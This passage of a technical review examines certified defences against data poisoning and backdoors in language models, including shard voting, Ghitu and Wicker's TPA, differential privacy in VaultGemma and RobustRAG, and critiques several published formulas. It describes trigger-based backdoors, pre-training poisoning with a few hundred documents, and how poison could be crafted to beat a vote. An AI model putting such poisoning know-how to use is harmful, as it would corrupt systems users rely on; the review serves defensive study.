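The weakest vote in the shop's answer is between "within" and "you", and both lead to a correct reply. A switch between them breaks stability, just as a switch from "Yes" to "No" would. The certified prefix therefore ends at the first point where the models might reasonably phrase things differently, usually early in ordinary prose. An average certified prefix of six tokens gives little idea of how far an attacker could change the meaning of an answer.

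Exact wording matters more when another program reads the output, because one different character in a command or an account number can be a serious error. The models also have fewer acceptable alternatives to split their votes between.

For ordinary prose, a certificate can cover the quality of the answer instead of its exact wording. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) does this for a different attack, which poisons the documents that a language model looks up to answer a question. Its defence, RobustRAG, runs the model on each group of documents separately. A simple majority vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, so RobustRAG either counts keywords across the separate answers or adds up the next-token probabilities from all the groups as the model extends a single shared answer.

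When the result is close, the version that adds probabilities can use the token the model would choose without any documents, which the attacker cannot influence. The defender works out the finite set of answers an attacker could cause, scores each against a reference answer, and certifies the lowest score. Rewording an answer does not weaken the certificate if the score stays the same. But the defender needs a reference answer and a reliable scoring method, which are available for test questions but seldom for questions from live customers.

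The shop may only want to prevent the answer from beginning with "No". Five changes are enough to alter the answer "Yes, within 30 days", but the attacker needs seven to make "No" win the first vote.

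## Certifying that a chosen harmful output cannot be induced

The shop wants to rule out one particular reply and doesn't mind if the wording of other replies changes. Ghitu and Wicker call this kind of guarantee validity. A harmful token is ruled out at a budget of r if no attacker can make it win the vote with r or fewer changes to the training data.

In their example, a user asks how to clean a surface. Changing the first word of the answer from "You" to "To" is harmless, but changing the answer to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia could poison someone. A stability certificate counts both changes as failures, while a validity certificate counts only the second. The validity certificate requires the defender to specify in advance which outputs are harmful. If the defender lists several, the radius is the smallest of the radii for the individual outputs.

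### The fewest votes an attacker must move

Suppose 20 models vote on the next token. Nine vote for A, six for B, three for C and two for the harmful token, H. Two changes to the training data can make B beat A by eight votes to seven, so the vote is stable against only one change. Making H win takes more changes, because H has to overtake both A and B.

Under the worst-case vote assumption, each change captures one model, which then votes for H. The attacker does best by always taking the vote from whichever rival is leading:

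| Changes | A | B | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

H ties with A after four changes and wins after five. The attacker therefore needs five changes, which makes the radius 4, unless H wins ties, in which case four changes are enough and the radius is 3.

For any set of votes, H can win once the number of captured models is at least the total number of votes that its rivals must lose. Wu and colleagues use this condition to find which actions an attacker could make an agent take. The radius is one less than the smallest number of changes that meets the condition. Ghitu and Wicker call their method for finding that smallest number Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA).

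TPA helps most when the models are split between harmless alternatives. If ten vote for "You" and ten for "To", changing one vote can alter the result, but a harmful token with no votes needs at least seven changed votes to win. TPA adds little when the vote is unanimous, because ten changed votes give the harmful token a tie and about the same number would let any other token win. Both guarantees are weak when votes are widely scattered. If all 20 models choose different tokens, an attacker who controls two of them can make any token win.

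### An older question about elections

Researchers studying elections had already asked how few voters someone must bribe to make a chosen candidate win. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, distinguish between making the candidate one of the winners, which takes four bribes in the example, and making them the only winner, which takes five. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* explains that a simple greedy algorithm finds the smallest number of bribes for elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins.

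The problem remains easy if some voters cost more to bribe or if some votes count for more, but it becomes NP-complete when both are true. The version with different prices is useful for defenders who know that some base models take more poisoned examples to capture.

Ghitu and Wicker describe TPA as the first algorithm to certify against targeted attacks, and say they know of no earlier formal guarantees against them. They overstate how new it is, since Wu and colleagues used the same condition in 2022. Wang and colleagues' proof for Finite Aggregation also rules out each rival label separately.

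Even the basic formula for shard voting gives a targeted guarantee if the defender applies it to A and H alone. A leads H by seven votes, so at least four votes must change for H to overtake A. TPA raises this minimum to five when H loses ties, because it also accounts for B's votes. The main new step is to apply such guarantees to generated text.

### An apparent error in the printed algorithm

The algorithm in Ghitu and Wicker's paper appears to return the wrong number. It starts a running total at the number of votes H already has, adds the votes that the attacker moves to H, and returns the total. An appendix describes this total as the target's cumulative vote count. The result is the number of votes H ends up with, but the radius should depend only on the votes the attacker has to move.

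For the votes 9, 6, 3 and 2, the printed formula gives 6, although five changes are enough for H to win. Subtracting H's original two votes gives 4, which is correct if H wins ties and slightly cautious if it doesn't. The paper's certificate for batches of prompts supports this reading, because it uses almost the same expression for the number of votes at which H catches up with its rivals, then subtracts H's original votes.

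The error makes no difference when H starts with no votes, but it can be large when H already has many. If A has 12 votes and H has 8, 3 changes are enough for H to win, while the printed formula gives 10. Ghitu and Wicker may have used correct code in their experiments, but the paper does not show whether they did.

### From one token to a whole phrase

To produce a harmful phrase, the attacker has to make each of its tokens win the vote in turn. Suppose the phrase is "Mix bleach with ammonia", each word is one token, and the harmful word loses ties. At each step, the models receive the phrase so far and vote on the next word.

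| Next word | Votes for it | Votes for other words | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 6 | 11 (Use), 3 (Wipe) | 3 |
| bleach | 12 | 8 (soap) | 0 |
| with | 19 | 1 (and) | 0 |
| ammonia | 0 | 17 (water), 3 (cold) | 9 |

Most models predict "water" at the last step, and an attacker needs at least nine changes to replace it with "ammonia". Fewer than nine changes cannot produce the phrase, even if every other step needs fewer. The largest number in the last column is therefore a lower bound on the changes needed for the whole phrase.

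Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest number instead, as they do for stability, where it is correct because changing any one token breaks the guarantee. The smallest number is still safe to use for a harmful phrase, but it will often be zero and therefore useless. It is zero in this example because the models would continue "Mix" with "bleach" without any attack, and almost any harmful text contains some words this predictable.

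The largest per-step number can still be lower than the number of changes the attacker needs, because the same captured models have to be used at every step. For example, five models might vote on a three-token phrase, with models 1 and 2 voting for the first harmful token, models 3 and 4 for the second, and models 2 and 5 for the third. At each step, the other three models all vote for the same harmless token. The attacker can win any one step by capturing one model that votes against the harmful token, but no single model votes against all three. The whole phrase therefore takes two changes, although each step alone takes one.

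TPA also works when each model writes a phrase on its own and votes for it as a unit, but the guarantee may be much weaker. The shop's 20 models split their votes among five phrases, which received six, five, four, three and two votes. The phrase with two votes was "No, all sales are". With three changes, an attacker can make it win by raising it to five votes and reducing the top two phrases to four each. When the models voted one token at a time, making "No" win took seven changes.

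Ghitu and Wicker test validity token by token by prompting every model again at each token. Using five-token phrases instead cuts the number of rounds to a fifth. In tests on OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B, with texts of up to 60 tokens, phrases gave guarantees similar to those from token voting. But a language model can predict every next token of a known text in a single pass, as it does during training, so a defender checking one fixed harmful text should not need a separate round for each token.

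### Certifying which tool an agent uses

Ghitu and Wicker tested TPA on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools such as a search engine or a calendar. They took 50,000 training examples covering the 150 most common tools in the Toucan dataset and divided them into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, using low-rank adapters.

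| Method | Accuracy | Median radius as reported | Time per response on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| Vote, all layers fine-tuned | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| Vote, last three layers fine-tuned | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

The reported radius is the number of changes an attacker would need, so the median prediction survives 248 insertions or deletions. Ghitu and Wicker describe this as protection against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. But modifying an example counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers only 124 modified examples, or about 0.25% of the dataset.

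The experiment treated every other valid tool call as unsafe. Ruling out all of these calls is nearly equivalent to guaranteeing that the chosen tool doesn't change, so the ordinary certificate for shard voting would give much the same result. The experiment shows that voting among 500 fine-tuned models is feasible, but gives little evidence about what TPA adds.

The median radius is also surprisingly close to the maximum of 250. If the radii are correct, at least 497 of the 500 models chose the same tool in the median case, although each had trained on only 100 examples. That is possible because they all started from the same model. Without any fine-tuning, all 500 would always agree and would be right 40% of the time.

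The error in the printed formula could also explain the figure. If 300 models choose one tool and 200 another, about 50 changes are enough to reverse the vote, but the printed formula gives 250. It gives about 250 whenever two tools split nearly all the votes. The vote counts would show whether the models really agreed so often.

The paper compares the vote's accuracy with the original model's, not with that of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown. The accuracy figure also measures only whether the agent chose the right tool. An attacker might leave the tool unchanged and alter its arguments, such as the address an email goes to.

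The 150 seconds is how long one processor takes to run all the models in turn. With enough processors to run them simultaneously, the response time would return to 0.3 seconds, but each response would still need 500 times the computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses almost six times faster, presumably because the other 13 layers are the same in every model and need to run only once. It also lowered accuracy and the median radius.

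### Validity after preference training

For preference training, Ghitu and Wicker used the same three models, dataset and 20 shards as in their stability tests. Many answer pairs in HH-RLHF contain a helpful but possibly unsafe reply and a harmless one. Ghitu and Wicker used the unsafe reply as the harmful text and calculated how many changes would make the models produce it.

The table compares stability with validity for the first token, using plain shard voting and TPA on one prompt at a time.

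| Model | 5 changes: stability / validity | 7 changes: stability / validity | 9 changes: stability / validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% / 99.1% | 58.5% / 82.6% | 45.5% / 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% / 98.5% | 26.8% / 65.6% | 9.6% / 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% / 95.6% | 50.2% / 72.6% | 22.5% / 38.6% |

Validity is much easier to certify than stability at five changes, because the models can disagree about harmless openings without a harmful one winning the vote. At nine changes, both guarantees require almost all 20 models to agree on one token, so the gap shrinks. Part of the remaining gap may come from the sampling temperature, which was 0.15 for validity and 0.25 for stability.

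At one change, every prompt passed the validity test with all three models. This can be correct only if the unsafe reply's first token was never the models' own first choice, which is surprising because safe and unsafe replies often begin with the same word, such as "I" or "You". Ghitu and Wicker may have excluded prompts where it was the first choice. The printed formula would also have wrongly passed those prompts, because it counts the votes that the harmful token already has. If 14 models had chosen the harmful token, the formula would return at least 14, when the correct answer is zero.

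The paper also reports a "validity horizon", the average length before an attacker can induce the harmful text. It is between 20 and 25 tokens with one change and falls to between eight and nine tokens with nine changes. By the printed definition, the horizon is the last position in the harmful reply at which the attacker cannot force the next token. But the attacker cannot get past the first such position, so a later last position does not necessarily mean better protection.

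If the horizon instead measures consecutive blocked tokens, 20 is hard to believe. Given the start of an unsafe reply, the models would have to avoid its next token 20 times in a row, even though common phrases and the ends of long words are easy to predict.

The radii in the tool-calling experiment were far larger, but this does not show that supervised fine-tuning is more secure than preference training. A vote can survive at most about half as many changes as there are shards, which is about 250 in the tool-calling experiment and ten here. The datasets, tasks and base models also differed. A fair comparison would use the same model, number of shards and amount of data per shard.

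### Several prompts at once

As they did for stability, Ghitu and Wicker adapt the collective certificate of Chen and colleagues to certify validity for a batch of prompts. At nine changes, they report a very large improvement for validity, compared with almost none for stability:

| Model | Stability: one prompt / batch | Validity: one prompt / batch |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.54% / 46.28% | 54.78% / 99.00% |
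| Gemma2-2B | 9.60% / 9.43% | 26.19% / 95.50% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.54% / 22.12% | 38.61% / 92.59% |

The printed formula for the validity batch has the same error as the one for stability. As printed, it requires K + 1 changes to make a model vote for the harmful token if it doesn't already, but the attacker can make only K changes in total, so under this formula the attacker can never gain a vote.

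With the costs as printed, a harmful token that starts with no votes cannot win at any budget, so scores would be close to 100%. The batch results for stability are close to the single-prompt results, which suggests that the stability code had the costs the right way round.

The single-prompt results show that the batch figures for validity are too high. At seven changes, 17.4% of the prompts for OLMo-1B had no validity certificate. If no model votes for the harmful token on such a prompt, the leading token has at most 14 votes.

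Now suppose the attacker captures nine of the 20 models at random and makes them vote for the harmful token on every prompt. If the leading token had 14 votes, there is a 78% chance that it keeps eight or fewer, and the harmful token then wins with nine. This chance may be lower if some models already vote for the harmful token, because capturing those models changes no votes, but it is at least 57%.

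A random choice of nine models would therefore, on average, change the first token to the harmful one on about 10% of all prompts. The attacker's best choice does at least as well as the average choice, so the batch certificate for OLMo-1B cannot exceed about 90%. The same calculation gives limits of about 80% for Gemma2-2B and 84% for Qwen1.5-4B. All three published figures are well above these limits. The gap could be explained if the batch tests used very different prompts, but the figures are best treated as unconfirmed.

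Correcting the costs would not make the certificate safe. The formula gives the attacker two points for capturing a model that voted for one of the leading tokens and one point for any other model, and it counts an attack as successful only if the points reach a certain total. Suppose two tokens have six votes each and the other eight models all choose different tokens. If the attacker captures seven of those eight, the harmful token gets seven votes and wins. But these captures earn only seven points, and the formula requires about 7.3, so it counts the prompt as safe.

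A defender can avoid both problems by counting the votes directly, as Chen and colleagues do for labels. The only difference is that, for the attack to succeed on a prompt, the harmful token itself must get more votes than every other token, or tie for the most and win the tie-break. Ghitu and Wicker's theorem also leaves out the final subtraction, so it gives the largest share of prompts the attacker can change as the share guaranteed to be safe.

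Ghitu and Wicker present the certificate as protection for whole conversations. If a model recommends a dangerous mixture and the user asks "Are you sure?", they count the attack as successful only if the model gives a harmful answer both times. However, the certificate limits how many prompts in a batch the attacker can change. It doesn't show that the attacker must succeed at every turn, and one harmful answer may be enough to hurt someone. If the attacker must succeed at every turn, the defender can treat the conversation like a harmful phrase, and the attacker needs at least as many changes as the hardest turn requires.

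### Testing the vote against a backdoor attack

Ghitu and Wicker also measured how well the vote resists an actual attack from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). They poisoned about 10% of the preference data by altering the preferred replies to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

Attack success is how much more often the model mentioned the target when the trigger was present, compared with a model trained on clean data. The table gives the results for a single model and for the vote among 20 models, at a temperature of 0.8.

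| Target | OLMo-1B: single / vote | Gemma2-2B: single / vote | Qwen1.5-4B: single / vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 15.7% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 0.4% | 40.5% / 2.9% |
| Trump | 47.0% / 1.9% | 5.9% / 1.6% | 32.3% / 1.5% |
| Starbucks | 37.1% / 3.0% | 8.4% / 0.9% | 11.9% / 0.2% |
| Tesla | 48.9% / 5.7% | 13.3% / 1.1% | 31.1% / 1.9% |

The vote reduced the attack's success in every case, and did so again at a temperature of 0.25. The certificates cannot explain this, because with 20 shards they cover at most about ten changes, far fewer than poisoning 10% of the data involves. One possible reason is the "poisoning overfitting" that Wang and Feizi found with images, in which each base model sees too few poisoned examples to learn the trigger.

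Each model in the vote was also trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the single model, and may not have had time to learn the link between the trigger and the target. Testing a single model trained just as briefly on the poisoned data would show how much of the protection comes from the vote.

Voting one token at a time may also hide a backdoor that the models have learned. If many of them would mention Tesla, but at different points in their answers, "Tesla" may never win a vote. An attacker who knows about the vote could write poisoned replies that all begin with the same sentence about Tesla, so that the models with the backdoor vote for the same words at the same points. Ghitu and Wicker did not test an attack designed to defeat the vote.

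## What the certificate leaves uncovered in a language model

The 20 base models in Ghitu and Wicker's preference-training tests all started as copies of one pre-trained model, and each was then trained on its own shard of preference data. If an attacker had poisoned the pre-training data, every copy could contain the same backdoor, and all 20 might vote for the attacker's answer. The certificate would then show the largest possible radius, because the vote would be unanimous and the formula accounts only for changes to the preference data.

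### A few hundred documents in pre-training

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker can poison a language model with far less than 0.1% of its pre-training text. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could insert. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The rest, all with the two smallest model sizes, used half or twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

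The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but was just as easy to poison.

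These percentages are correct, but the paper's abstract contains a small error. It describes the training sets as ranging from 6 to 260 billion tokens at the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the smallest model gets 12 billion tokens, and the 6 billion figure comes from extra runs on half the usual data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

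This doesn't contradict the lethal dose conjecture, under which a larger training set can tolerate more poison. The conjecture limits what the best possible defence can achieve, and an undefended model may fail at a much smaller dose. Clean documents also rarely contain the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to outnumber clean examples of how to respond to it.

Souly and colleagues found that further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened one such backdoor, but they did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pre-training data of agents with up to four billion parameters and kept all the later training clean. A trigger could still make the agents run an attacker's command, and the attack succeeded more often in larger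 agents.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Backdoors may last longer because clean fine-tuning data rarely contain the trigger, so fine-tuning does little to correct the model's response to it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also compares poisoned models of four sizes, but its scaling curves measure only how well the models predict clean text, which gives little evidence of how they respond to triggers.

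### More than 500 separate models

A defender could remove the shared weights by pre-training each base model separately on its own shard of the corpus. To survive 250 inserted documents, the winning token must lead by 500 votes, or by 501 if it loses ties. Even with a unanimous vote, the defender therefore needs 501 models to be safe however ties are broken. The defender needs about 1,000 if the winner's lead is only half the total number of votes, or if the attacker replaces 250 existing documents and each replacement counts as two changes.

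The table shows what training 501 models would involve for corpora of three sizes, at 20 tokens per parameter. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The last column compares this computation with that needed to train a single 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens.

| Whole corpus | Tokens per model | Parameters per model | Total training computation |
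|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 0.52 billion | 26 million | 1/500 |
| 13 trillion tokens | 26 billion | 1.3 billion | 5 times |
| 130 trillion tokens | 260 billion | 13 billion | 500 times |

In the first row, the 501 models have 13 billion parameters in total, so running them all takes about as much computation per token as the single large model. Training them takes far less computation than training the large model, but their quality is lower because each has only 26 million parameters and was trained on a 500th of the text. Voting is unlikely to make up for this, because a vote among weak image classifiers was only slightly more accurate than one of them alone.

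A corpus of 13 trillion tokens allows more useful models, but running 501 of them takes as much computation per token as running a single model with about 650 billion parameters, and the answers still come from small models. The defender would need ten times as much text to give each voter as much data as the original 13-billion-parameter model had.

In practice, such a defence would probably withstand far more than 250 poisoned documents. Models with 1.3 billion parameters are within the range that Souly and colleagues tested, where 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor and 250 succeeded. An attacker would therefore need roughly 25,000 to 63,000 documents to plant it in 251 of the 501 models. This estimate covers only one kind of attack, but a certificate has to hold even if a single document is enough to corrupt a model.

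### Differential privacy as a certificate

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can affect a single model, so it doesn't require a vote. The usual method calculates how each example in a batch would change the model's weights and scales down any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes, adds random noise and updates the weights. The noise makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether any one example was in the training data.

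Let p₀ be the probability that training on clean data produces a model with some bad behaviour, and let p₁ be the probability after one example changes. Training is (ε, δ)-private if, for every possible behaviour and every such change,

p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ.

This is a certificate against poisoning, but it limits the probability of a bad outcome rather than ruling it out. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. The probability is over the random choices in training, so the guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot see or influence them.

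For a group of k changed examples, the defender applies the inequality k times, which gives

p_k ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially as the attacker adds examples. This is why Jia and colleagues found that a defence based on differential privacy protected well against a few poisoned digits but soon lost its effect as their number grew.

*VaultGemma* (2025), a report by Google's VaultGemma Team, describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy throughout pre-training. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model with such a guarantee. It was trained on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B. The guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10, where each example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

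The table applies the group formula to those values. In the middle column, training on clean data would produce the bad behaviour with a probability of 0.1%, and in the last column it would never do so.

| Poisoned sequences | Highest probability if p₀ = 0.1% | Highest probability if p₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 5.5% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 40% | below 0.001% |
| 4 | no guarantee | below 0.001% |
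| 10 | no guarantee | 0.8% |
| 12 | no guarantee | 46% |
| 13 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack average 1,680 tokens, so they would fill more than 400 sequences. A direct analysis of the noise could cover more sequences than the general formula, but is unlikely to cover that many.

A single poisoned document can exceed the number of poisoned sequences that the certificate covers. A document of 1,680 tokens extends over two or three sequences. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although the number was below three for most sources, and each repeated sequence counts separately towards that limit. In the worst case, one document therefore appears in at least 14 sequences.

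Packing may cause another problem, because Google joined short documents and split long ones to fill the sequences. An inserted document can change many later sequences if it shifts the text that follows, just as an inserted record can change every shard when the defender assigns examples in file order. The guarantee applies to the sequences after packing, so a defender who wants a limit per document would have to pack the text so that an insertion changes only nearby sequences.

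Private training also makes the model less capable. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a set of easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. The VaultGemma Team likens its model's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

A developer can use differential privacy only in fine-tuning, which takes less compute, but *VaultGemma* notes that this protects only the fine-tuning data. Shard voting used only in fine-tuning has the same limitation. A developer can combine the two methods by pre-training with differential privacy and then taking a vote among fine-tuned copies, because the privacy guarantee still holds after any further training that doesn't reuse the pre-training data. At current values of ε, though, the pre-training guarantee would cover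 only a handful of sequences.

### Bounds on the parameters of a single model

Running many models for every answer takes a lot of computation, even if they share most of their weights. The 500 tool-calling models needed 150 seconds per response on one processor. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2026) avoids this by calculating how far poisoned data could move the parameters of one ordinary model.

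This method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter during training. The limits start out equal because the attacker cannot affect the initial weights. For each batch, the method computes the largest and smallest update that any permitted poison could cause, given everything the attacker could have done in earlier batches, and widens the limits accordingly. When training ends, every model the attacker could have produced lies within the limits. A prediction is safe if all the models within the limits give the same answer.

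Suppose a model has a single weight, each batch has 100 examples, and the training method limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. An attacker who replaces two examples in a batch can change the average gradient by at most 0.04. At a learning rate of 0.1, this moves the weight by at most 0.004. After 500 such batches, the weight could have moved by 2 in either direction. The true limits are wider, because once the weight has moved, the clean examples also produce different gradients.

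The poisoning budget here applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. A certificate for two poisoned examples per batch also covers an attacker who poisons only two examples in total, but it greatly overstates what that attacker could do because it allows for two new poisoned examples in every batch. The method also assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, although the poison that shifts one parameter furthest will usually not do the same for the others.

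These calculations typically take less than twice as long as ordinary training, and the finished model runs at its normal speed. The drawback is that the limits become very wide in large models. Sosnin and colleagues tested the following:

- a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, which predicted household electricity use
- the last part of a small image network, with 100 units, which learned to recognise an additional eye disease from retinal scans
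- the final layers of PilotNet, a network that steers a car, with 100, 50 and 10 units.

For the retinal scans, each batch contained 6,000 images, half of them showing the additional disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch. Like shard voting on a pre-trained model, this guarantee assumes that the earlier layers are clean.

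On MNIST, with an attacker who could only flip labels, the method never did better than a vote among 3,000 models. The limits tend to weaken exponentially as layers are added, and VaultGemma, a small language model by current standards, has 26 layers. Choosing among hundreds of thousands of tokens adds another difficulty, because the method gives weaker guarantees when there are many possible outputs. The method is not currently a practical replacement for voting in language models.

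### When a certificate covers a trigger

A voting certificate covers a trigger if the defender computes the certificate for the prompt containing the trigger, the number of poisoned examples is within the radius, and the shared weights are clean.

Suppose a customer asks whether they can return some shoes, and the shop's models vote 14 to 4 for "Yes", which gives a radius of 5. Another customer ends the same question with the letters "cf", and the vote becomes 11 to 9, which gives a radius of only 1. The shop can calculate the radius for each prompt as it arrives and pass any answer with a small radius to a member of staff, even if it doesn't know that "cf" is a trigger.

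The certificate guarantees that clean training data would have led to the same answer to this prompt, including the trigger "cf". It does not guarantee the same answer if the trigger is removed. Even models trained on clean data might obey an instruction in the prompt such as "ignore the shop's rules". Ghitu and Wicker therefore treat a trigger as a possible consequence of poisoned training data and don't give the attacker a separate budget for changing prompts.

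### Smoothing a model that may already have a backdoor

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a case that shard voting does not cover. A developer downloads a pre-trained model that may contain a backdoor and wants to fine-tune it as a text classifier, but has no access to its training data. The attacker later inserts a trigger into the text.

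The defence adds random noise to the last ten layers while fine-tuning the model, then makes 20 copies with different noise. Before classifying a text, it changes small parts of the text and measures how much the prediction shifts. The parts with the largest effect are the most likely to contain a trigger, so the defence scrambles them more than the rest. The copies then vote on the scrambled versions.

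The radius counts changed words in the prompt, as a share of its length, not poisoned training examples. Let p be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, t the number of tokens in the trigger, and ω the probability that the defence scrambles any one of them. The prediction is safe if

p − (1 − ω^t) > 0.5.

With 20 unanimous copies and 95% confidence, p is about 0.86, so ω must be above 0.91 for a trigger of five tokens. The defence can scramble that much of the suspicious part without ruining the whole text, but only if the search has found the trigger, which the proof assumes.

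The proof also assumes that on a clean text, the smoothed model gives the same answer as a model that never had a backdoor. He and colleagues write that a small enough learning rate approximately ensures this. But a small learning rate mainly keeps the weights close to those of the downloaded model, which may be poisoned. The assumption is hard to check because the developer has no clean model to compare with.

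In tests on models from BERT, with about 110 million parameters, to LLaMA3-8B, the defence gave better protection than earlier ones, but it was far from complete. Under one of the strongest attacks on film reviews, the trigger still worked 45% of the time with BERT and 27% with LLaMA3-8B. With TextGuard, the defence that divides words into groups, the figures were 53% and 30%.

He and colleagues report an average radius of 35% of the tokens for film reviews, which is surprisingly large for a defence that short triggers can still often defeat. They describe the radius as the largest share of tokens they could change while the prediction stayed correct with high probability, which sounds more like a test result than a proven bound.

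### Poisoned reference material

Some systems use material from outside their training data each time they make a prediction. An attacker can poison that material without touching the training data, so a certificate for the training data gives no protection against this attack.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers classifiers that have only a few labelled examples per class. These classifiers use models such as CLIP, which converts images and text descriptions into lists of numbers so that matching pairs are close together. The paper's defence, LeFCert, measures the distance from a new image to each labelled image in a class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It combines this average with the distance to the class's text description and chooses the class with the shortest combined distance.

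Suppose a class has five labelled images, at distances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 from the new image. Dropping the smallest and largest distances gives an average of 4. An attacker who can replace one image can raise this average to at most 6, by replacing the image at distance 2 with one very far away, so that the remaining distances are 4, 5 and 9. The attacker can also lower the average to 3, by replacing the image at distance 9 with a copy of the new image. The prediction is safe if the highest possible average for the winning class is below the lowest possible average for every other class.

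On Tiered-ImageNet, a set of photographs for this kind of task, LeFCert had a certified accuracy of 92% when the attacker could replace three labelled examples. FCert, an earlier method that ignored the text descriptions, had 70%. LeFCert needs only one model and no retraining, and it certified five images in less than a second. But it protects only the labelled examples and assumes that CLIP is clean. Lai and colleagues tested it on images and on GraphCLIP, a similar model for the nodes of a graph. Both tests involved choosing one of a few classes, which is much simpler than generating text.

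*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* presents RobustRAG, a defence that runs a language model on separate groups of retrieved passages. It is designed for an attacker who can write anything in the malicious passages and choose where they appear in the ranking, but who controls only a few of the retrieved passages. Most of the tests allowed one malicious passage in ten.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly whatever the malicious passage contained, while the ordinary system had no guarantee. RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

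For a web search, it is reasonable to assume at most one malicious passage if the search engine is trustworthy, since an attacker would find it hard to get many pages into the top ten results. A company's own document store may be easier to fill with malicious passages. No method can help when the malicious passages outnumber the useful ones, unless the system has another reliable source of information.

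These certificates measure different attacks, so their radii are not comparable.

| Defence | What the budget counts | What must be clean | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard voting after pre-training | Fine-tuning examples | The pre-trained weights | A label, a token or a text |
| Fuzzed smoothing | Changed tokens in the prompt | The fine-tuning data | A label |
| LeFCert | Labelled reference examples | The pre-trained model and the new input | A label |
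| RobustRAG | Retrieved passages | The language model and the question | The quality of an answer |

A defender may need protection against poisoned training data and malicious retrieved passages at once. Suppose 20 models, each fine-tuned on its own shard, read ten retrieved passages one at a time and vote on a label after each, giving 200 votes. Three inserted training examples can affect three models, or 30 votes, and one malicious passage can affect 20. Three votes belong to both groups, so the attacker controls at most 47. The result is safe if the winner leads by more than twice that number, or 94 votes. The proof is the same as for ordinary shard voting, but each answer needs 200 model runs, and the winner needs a clear lead even though some honest passages may be useless.

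### Contributors who supply many examples

A certified radius of 20 examples does not cover a customer who uploads 100 reviews. Suppose the shop uses 50 shards and assigns each review by its text. If the 100 reviews fall at random, they reach about 43 of the shards. A customer who knows the rule can adjust the wording to reach all 50, so the defender has to assume that this one customer controls every vote.

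The remedy is to put all of a contributor's reviews in the same shard by hashing the customer's account number instead of the text. The customer can then control only one of the 50 votes, however many reviews they write. If 40 models vote for one answer and six for another, the lead of 34 votes gives a radius of 17 accounts when the winner also wins ties. An account that rewrites all its reviews stays in its shard, so it counts as one change rather than two.

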